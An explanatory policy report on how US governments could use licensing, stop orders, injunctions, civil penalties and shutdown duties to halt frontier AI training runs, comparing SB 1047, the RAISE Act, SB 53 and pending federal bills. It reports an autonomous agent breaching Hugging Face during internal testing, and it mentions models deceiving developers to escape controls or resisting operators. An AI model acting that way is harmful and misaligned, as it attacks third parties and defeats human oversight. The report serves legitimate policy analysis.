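# Injunctions, licensing and civil penalties as non-criminal ways to stop precursor AI development

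## What it means to stop AI development before harm occurs

Precursor development is work that could lead to a prohibited AI system but has not yet produced one. The usual example is a large training run, the weeks or months of computing in which a model acquires its abilities. A government can try to stop such work by prosecuting the people who do it. It can also use non-criminal tools: licences, stop orders, court injunctions, civil penalties and a duty on developers to keep a working means of shutdown. Either way, officials need to know what they can lawfully do, and how soon, when a company appears to be training a system that the law forbids or ought to forbid and no one has yet been harmed.

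Governments have mostly regulated dangerous technology after an accident. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, in response to a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher (2025) cite this case in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI restrictions might fare in American courts. They think a reaction may come too late for AI, since a society might not recover from a system that surpasses human intelligence. Many people dispute that premise, but even if it is wrong, acting early is legally difficult because courts usually work from evidence of injury, and an official who acts before a model exists has only a forecast.

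### The stages of a training run

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers build it in roughly six stages, although they often overlap stages or go back a step.

In the planning stage, the company decides the model's size, data and amount of computation, and runs small experiments to predict how the large model will perform. Legal duties can begin at this stage. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with a duty to notify the government of a planned run. That duty could grow into a risk assessment, in which the company submits a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and later into preapproval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expects the added burden to be small, because companies plan and check such expensive projects anyway.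 This is more convincing for notification than for preapproval, because preapproval lets a regulator delay the run.

Next the company obtains computing power, or "compute", in the form of thousands of specialised chips, which it buys or rents in data centres. Few firms make these chips and the buildings that house them are hard to hide, so Belfield proposes making access to large concentrations of chips depend on compliance with safety rules. Chip sellers, landlords and cloud providers also keep records, so investigators do not have to rely on the developer's word.

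In the next stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. According to Belfield, training the most capable systems in 2024 took months and a large share of a company's computing power, and only a few companies could attempt it, once or twice a year.

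Lawmakers often attach duties to this stage through a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a legal duty applies. When Belfield wrote, the common threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over the whole training run. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ on Belfield's figures, a fifth of that. Regulators care about what a model can do, but they often learn this only after training or even after release, so the threshold serves as a stand-in that an official can check beforehand.

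Belfield would halt training runs that fail to meet set standards, such as giving prior notice. To find these runs, auditors could study usage reports from the largest data centres or send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor does not learn what it is computing. Halting a run need not destroy any work, because developers save copies of the weights during training and can resume from the last one. An order that only stops the chips therefore leaves the company with a partly trained model.

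After pretraining, developers train the raw model further on chosen examples and on tasks with scored results, so that it follows instructions, works through problems, operates software and refuses some requests. This can increase its abilities considerably. A law that covers only pretraining can therefore miss a dangerous step, particularly where a company starts from an older model. Further training could also be used to fix a model, and Belfield suggests that a regulator could require it, using different data, if tests do not show the model to be acceptably safe.

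Internal use begins when staff use the model for programming, research or testing, before any customer has it. Harm to outsiders can start at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A rule that applies only from release would come too late to prevent such a breach.

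A company can release a model in two main ways: it can keep the model on servers it controls and let customers send it requests, or it can publish the weights so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The company can withdraw the model later only if it has not published the weights. Mark and Scher therefore treat training, publication of weights and customer access as separate steps, each of which could need its own approval.

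The US government cut off customers' access to AI models once in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). About two weeks later, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access to Fable (Fortune, 2026).

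An official can thus take a hosted model offline in an evening. The same kind of letter would do much less to stop a training run, because the letter rested on export law and a developer that trains a model on American servers sends nothing abroad. According to Rozenshtein, controls on the weights would apply mainly to the company's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

### The civil tools and the shutdown duty

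A licence, which some bills call a permit, is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Licensing is convenient for officials because training without a licence is itself the violation, whatever the model can do. Mark and Scher draw on three American agencies as examples. The FAA approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration deals with a drug's developer at several points between laboratory and market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it, which is perhaps the closest parallel to a licence for training followed by a licence for release.

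A stop order is a government agency's command to halt an activity, and it is binding without a prior court judgment. The company can usually challenge the order afterwards, but it must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. An injunction is a court's command to do or stop doing something, so the official has to persuade a judge before the company must stop. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial, so it can halt a training run that might otherwise finish before the case is decided.

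A civil penalty is money owed to the state for breaking a law, and it doesn't require a criminal conviction. It discourages violations by making them cost more than they earn, but it doesn't directly stop development. A company that expects a new model to bring in billions may treat a small fixed penalty as a business expense. Legislators often address this by increasing the penalty for each day the violation continues.

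Shutdown capability is a developer's technical ability to halt a model's training or operation, kept ready in advance. A statute can require developers to maintain this capability, empower an agency to order its use, or do both. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill, would do both. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Without the duty to maintain the capability, an agency might issue a valid order to a company that cannot carry it out quickly.

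These tools work best together. A licensing law makes an unapproved training run unlawful, and a stop order requires the company to halt it. If the company resists, a court backs the order with an injunction, and penalties accumulate until the company complies.

### Inchoate offences and standards of proof

The criminal alternative is an inchoate offence, a crime committed before the intended harm occurs. In most American jurisdictions, attempt means intending to commit a crime and taking a substantial step towards it. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and many statutes also require at least one of them to have acted to advance the plan. Criminal preparation covers earlier acts, such as gathering materials, which American law generally doesn't punish unless a legislature has created a specific offence. Britain's Parliament created one in 2006 for preparing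 terrorist acts.

Suppose a statute made it a crime to build a certain kind of AI system. Ordering the chips might count only as preparation. Starting pretraining looks more like a substantial step, and messages between executives and engineers might prove an agreement. But attempt and conspiracy both require the finished act to be a crime, so a prosecutor cannot bring either charge if no legislature has prohibited the system. Intent is also a problem, because developers cannot fully predict what a training run will produce and may sincerely expect the model to stay within the law.

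The standard of proof sets how sure a judge or jury must be. Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence, which American courts reserve for some weightier civil questions, such as whether to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital, requires that the claim be highly probable. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which courts generally decline to express as a percentage. If the evidence left a judge 70 percent sure that a company had crossed a compute threshold, the government would meet the preponderance standard, probably fail the clear and convincing standard, and certainly fail the criminal one.

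What the government has to prove can matter as much as the standard of proof. Electricity bills and chip records might prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations without a permit. But little evidence available during the run would prove, even on the balance of probabilities, that the finished model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Criminal law generally punishes a blameworthy person for a past act. Civil tools target the activity itself, and an official can generally use them even against a company that has acted in good faith. There are exceptions, since some civil penalties depend on knowledge or carelessness, and defying an injunction can lead to punishment for contempt of court. Still, this difference explains why someone who mainly wants to stop the development would look to civil law first. A prosecution can send the people responsible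 to prison but leave the model's weights on a server, whereas an injunction can deal with the weights without deciding anyone's guilt.

Powers that need less proof are also easier to misuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the president, warns that an administration could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own. It calls for disclosure and court review of any restriction. Anthropic had just had to withdraw its two newest models from all its customers, but its statement on the June order still supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute.

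### US law in December 2026

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, then amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and added an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These are transparency laws that require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not to get permission to train.

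Congress appears to have passed no statute specifically to let an agency halt a training run, so an official who found a dangerous one would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concluded that existing powers could not support a full system for licensing the creation of frontier models. The closest existing power came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry towards national defence. In theory the government could use it to order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, though the institute called such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Mark and Scher also conclude that approval rules need new legislation, because courts now expect Congress to give an agency clear authority before it regulates a matter of major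 economic or political significance. Even the June letter had an uncertain legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt "releases" a model's technology in the sense the export rules require, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

Several bills would give the government a power designed to stop AI development before it causes harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, named SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Another, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright, along with systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics" such as the capacity to deceive humans (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed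 by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). All of these bills are still proposals. For now, the White House relies on an accord with developers that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Under the accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

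## What California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act provided

California and New York have come closer than Congress to giving an official the means to halt a training run. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state replaced the act's entire operative text with a milder version in March 2026. Neither was a licensing law, because a developer that met its duties could train a model without anyone's permission. Officials' powers over developers that neglected those duties changed considerably from draft to draft.

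### Which models SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Developers would estimate the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that further trained an existing covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

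This test would have been hard to apply near the threshold. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, like the results and continue past 10²⁶. It would then be training a covered model without having met the bill's pre-training requirements, and the bill had no express rule for that case.

California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. If better methods had made it possible to train a dangerous model from scratch for $50 million, the agency could not have extended the law to that model.

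### Duties before training began

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime for a person, and other harms of comparable gravity.

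The protocol also had to describe when the developer would shut the model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general, who could demand the full version. An investigator would therefore have had a written standard to hold the developer to from the first day of training.

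A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the operation of any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled. The definition did not cover stored files, including partly trained weights, or copies of published weights on other people's machines. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a sensible precaution if power companies or hospitals depended on the model.

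Under SB 1047, the developer would have set the conditions for a shutdown in its own protocol. No agency could have ordered one, so an official who thought a shutdown was needed would have had to go to court.

SB 1047 also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using such a model for anything other than training or reasonable evaluation. A company that came to believe its half-trained model was dangerous could therefore have continued training it without breaching this prohibition, although it would still have owed a more general duty of reasonable care.

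### Duties on data centres

SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that are joined by a fast network, have a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and can be used to train AI. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real runs would take longer because chips seldom reach their theoretical maximum.

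When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing power again. It had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from, keep records of its checks for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

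These rules would have given investigators a second set of records and a second place to halt a training run. But operators would have had no duty to turn away a customer that lacked a safety protocol, or to alert the attorney general on their own initiative. The rules would also have added little where a developer trained in its own data centre, because they concerned customers. An operator that broke them would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

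### How enforcement changed between drafts

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 in a stricter form than its final text. The early version centred on a "positive safety determination", a developer's own finding, before training, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in the planned model. A developer that made this finding was exempt from most of the other duties, but it had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Perjury is a crime, so an executive who signed a false certificate would have risked prosecution, even though the scheme was otherwise civil.

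Legislators first renamed the determination and then dropped it. In August 2024, after criticism from AI companies including Anthropic, they also removed the perjury provision and replaced the Frontier Model Division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve regulations and guidance but not individual models. Under the final bill, a senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance instead of the sworn certificate. The first statement would be due within 30 days after the developer released the model or first used it for something other than training and evaluation. The main training run would usually be over by then.

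Even the first draft did not create a licence requirement, because the developer made the safety determination itself and did not need the state's agreement. But the determination would have given investigators a signed forecast of the model's abilities to compare with the company's internal messages. In the final version, the main document available to them at that stage was the safety protocol.

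The August amendments also narrowed the penalties. The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, but only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation.

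The bill listed injunctions separately from penalties and did not require harm or an imminent threat before a court could issue one. If a company had begun a $500 million training run with no means of shutting it down, the attorney general could have asked a judge to halt the run until the company built the shutdown capability. The attorney general could not have collected a penalty if nobody had suffered harm and no threat was imminent. The judge's decision on the injunction would have depended on the general law of injunctions.

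An order of this kind would probably have only paused the run, since the company could have built the missing capability, shown it to the court and resumed. A company that had completed every formal step would have been harder to stop, even if early tests of its model looked alarming, because the attorney general would have had to argue that continuing the run breached the duty of reasonable care. The bill directed courts assessing reasonable care to consider the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. Such a dispute would have needed expert evidence, and the run could have continued while the two sides gathered it.

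### The veto and the sponsors' reply

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the coverage test. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not.

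Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to amend it. He added that companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly.

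The bill's fixed $100 million floor gives some support to Newsom's point about small models. That point is compatible with his second, since a rule can both burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But a test based on the setting in which a system operates cannot help an official decide whether to stop a training run, because a model in training has no such setting yet. In his veto message, Newsom did not propose a substitute for compute that would work at that stage.

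### The RAISE Act as signed

New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), took much of its vocabulary from SB 1047 but imposed its duties at a later stage. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask for an injunction without first showing harm.

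The definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, so a developer could not avoid the ban by using a dangerous system only in-house. But the definition excluded training, development and evaluation. The attorney general could therefore have used the deployment ban to ask a court to keep a finished model out of use, but not to stop the training run that produced it.

The definition of a large developer left another gap, because it covered only companies that had already trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A new company would have been outside the act throughout its first large training run.

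### What survived the March 2026 amendment

The amendment reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. It also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, to receive reports and write rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's alert to clients, lists three changes: a narrower definition of large developers, lower penalties and the later date. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the law still contained the deployment ban and the injunction.

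The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, repealed the December article and replaced it with a new one, so an old provision survives only if the new article repeats it. The new article does not prohibit deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its enforcement section, 1427, lets the attorney general sue "to recover a civil penalty" and does not mention injunctions.

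Section 1424 preserves remedies under other laws. One, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business. A developer that repeatedly broke the RAISE Act might face an injunction under that section. But the attorney general would have to show a pattern of violations, and the court would most naturally order the company to do what the act requires, such as publish a document or report an incident.

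The amended act restricts development in one place, section 1428, which bars a large developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people. The act does not require the developer to show that the model is safe, and it gives the office no express power to refuse a complete filing. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, or $100,000 for a 100-day training run.

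The new rules improve coverage by reaching a developer once it has begun training a frontier model, so a first run no longer falls outside the act. But they also weaken coverage, because the main duties now apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up that had not yet sold anything could raise billions from investors and train a very large model while having few duties under the act.

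Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework promised to pause training when a model reached a certain ability, and the company kept training anyway, it could owe a penalty. But companies write their own frameworks, and a cautious lawyer might advise leaving that promise out.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, is the model for New York's amended act. The two laws have the same compute and revenue thresholds and require the same kind of framework. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, according to Morrison Foerster. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It has no deployment ban and no provision for an injunction to enforce its safety duties.

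SB 53's first serious test was the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the breach serious enough to require a report under the law. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's amended RAISE Act has essentially the same definition, so it would probably not have covered the breach either.

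SB 1047 and the December version of RAISE had wider definitions, which covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach might have qualified, although OpenAI could have disputed whether an attack on one company showed such a risk. A report would have told officials about the testing within three days but would not have stopped it.

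In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor such models for potential serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would help officials learn of problems earlier, but the proposal as Constantin describes it includes no power to halt a training run.

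Several state attorneys general also sent OpenAI a joint letter demanding that it stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the work was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter was not a stop order, so declining would not itself break any law.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, seeking money and an order to end the risky activities (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 might still matter to the case, because unfair competition law can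 incorporate breaches of other statutes. For instance, the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, which could violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

No enforcement action directly under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the amended RAISE Act is not yet in force. The California suit suggests that a prosecutor might prefer older law because the general statutes offer an injunction and SB 53 does not. The complaint also illustrates a limit on any shutdown duty, which is that a company cannot use its shutdown capability on an attack it has not noticed. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major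 AI laboratory has identified.

### Which text could have stopped a training run

| Text | When duties begin | Ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | Main penalties | Injunction in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Before training | Yes, but training and evaluation exempt | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk | Yes |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Before deployment | Yes, but training, development and evaluation exempt | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
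| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Filing before development; framework once training has begun | No | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework once training has begun | No | $1 million per violation | No |

Only SB 1047 would have given an official a direct way to stop a training run, and it never became law. The attorney general would have had to find a breach of a duty that applied before or during training, then persuade a judge that halting the run was the right remedy. The clearest breach would have been starting training without a shutdown capability or a safety protocol. A company with a dangerous project could have avoided that breach by putting both in place.

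The RAISE Act as signed could have kept a finished model out of use, which might have discouraged a company from paying to train it, but the act could not have interrupted the training run. The amended act makes development without a filing unlawful, but the company can cure that violation by submitting a form and a payment, and the act's own remedy is a daily charge. SB 53 can penalise a developer for breaking its published commitments during training but cannot make it stop training.

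### The threat of federal preemption

Federal law could override even these limited state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Congress can set a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which prevents states from requiring more.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify them, and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Developers must obey a state law until the task force persuades a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.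 In a law-firm note from the same month, *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) advised New York businesses to follow the preemption debate as well as the act.

An act of Congress would be a more serious threat to state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Even a three-year ban on state rules would give developers time to train several generations of models.

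Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors want "uniform" national rules so that companies do not face different ones in each state. The rules would cover developers' disclosures, outside audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, which are much the same subjects that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover. If "uniform" means that states may not require more, the bill would displace most of both laws, though it would also create a federal emergency power that neither state has.

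In November 2026 Trahan proposed leaving stricter state laws in place, which would make the federal standards a minimum. California could still pass a new version of SB 1047 with duties that apply before training and are enforceable by injunction, and New York could restore its deployment ban. The FRONTIER Act's supporters could answer that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state would in effect set the national rule.

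New York's amended RAISE Act lets the new office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. This reduces duplicate paperwork without taking away the state's power to act.

The wording of a preemption clause would also matter for California's suit against OpenAI. A clause limited to state laws written specifically for frontier AI would not affect public nuisance or unfair competition law, but one covering any state law as applied to the development of AI models might give OpenAI a new defence. The broader clause could also close off the only legal route a state is now using to ask a court to restrain a developer's testing.

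## Requiring a licence before training begins

Under a licensing law, an official trying to stop a training run would have to prove much less than SB 1047 would have required of California's attorney general. The official would only need to show that the run is large enough to need a licence and that the company does not have one, regardless of what the model might do or what its makers intend. Chip records and a register of licences could establish both facts within days.

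It is still hard to judge whether a training run is safe enough, but the developer has to show that it is, in an application, before training starts. This matters most when there is little evidence, because a developer that can't prove safety doesn't get a licence. If the government had to prove danger instead, it would lose its case.

A licensing law cannot by itself stop a company from training in secret, so officials would still need other tools to find and end unlicensed runs.

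### Who has to apply

Legislators can base a licence requirement on computing power, cost or the results of capability tests. With a compute threshold, the developer and the regulator both know before the run starts whether the law applies. A cost threshold spares small companies, but outsiders have trouble checking what a run cost, because chip prices change and large buyers negotiate private discounts.

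Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so the law would have to rely on tests of something else, most obviously the developer's latest finished model. If that model gave real help with designing a pathogen, the developer would need a licence for any larger training run. A new developer with no earlier model would escape this requirement, so capability tests work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

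The law also needs a rule, which SB 1047 lacked, for runs that grow past the threshold. A licensing statute could require every unlicensed run to stop at the threshold. It could also count the computing power used to train a model's earlier versions, so that a company could not avoid the licence requirement by dividing one large run into five small ones.

### What the application contains

An application would start with a prediction of what the model will be able to do. Developers already make such predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used smaller training runs, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text. The company also forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller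 ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A regulator could therefore expect a good estimate of a model's general skill and a much weaker one of any particular dangerous ability.

The second part is a safety case, the structured argument for safety that Belfield suggested. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments by their main claim: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model would behave well even though it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Before training, a developer can support the first claim only with forecasts and the second only with plans, and it has almost no evidence about how a model that does not exist yet would behave. A safety case at this stage is therefore partly a promise to test the model at set points and stop if the results are bad.

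The developer would also submit a security plan, because the licence's conditions would not bind a thief who copied the weights. In 2024 RAND, a research institute, proposed five levels of protection for model weights, ranging from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. A statute could set the required level according to the size of the training run.

### Who decides, and what silence means

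Congress could give licensing decisions to a single official who answers to the president or to a commission whose members serve fixed terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members, and no more than three may belong to one party. A single official can act faster but is easier for a president to pressure, which makes the government more likely to favour one company over its rivals.

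Agencies miss deadlines, so the statute has to specify whether an application is approved or refused when the agency does not reply in time. Approval by default means that an overworked agency lets risky runs go ahead without reading the applications. If applications are refused by default, a backlog becomes a ban that no legislator voted for. A company in that position can ask a court under federal law to compel a decision that the agency has unreasonably delayed. But the judge usually orders the agency only to decide, not to approve the application, and the lawsuit can easily take longer than the planned run.

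### Conditions and suspension

A regulator that is unsure about a run can attach conditions to a licence instead of refusing it. For example, it might allow a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations but require the company to pause for tests at 1 × 10²⁶ and again at 2 × 10²⁶. Other conditions could require the company to keep a working shutdown capability, admit inspectors and report any ability that exceeds the forecast. Conditions also make it much easier to stop a licensed run later, because an official can point to a specific condition the company has broken instead of arguing about whether it took reasonable care.

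Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, an agency must usually give a licence holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it before suspending the licence. The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. This exception would presumably cover a model that resisted its operators during a test, but probably not a late report.

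### The permit scheme in the Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would first pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, half the number used to train GPT-4. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

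When the pause ends depends on politics as well as safety. Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department, and a president could do so by leaving posts empty. A company could do little to hurry either. A drafter who wanted only a temporary pause would add an expiry date or an interim procedure for urgent applications.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The word "charter" suggests a comparison with banking, where the government charters a bank once and then supervises it. The bill would also control individual systems. According to Roll Call, the department's rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. An official would therefore have simple grounds for acting against a training run if the company had no charter, had not submitted a plan, or had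 departed from its plan.

*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could also adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed. An expert advisory board would give the department independent technical advice, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, does not describe any power for the board to overrule the secretary.

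The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, so no charter would cover it. The sponsors' early summary defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports a later definition, which covers a system that exceeds human ability or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A developer whose system only matched human performance would face the ban under the early wording but might qualify for a charter under the later one.

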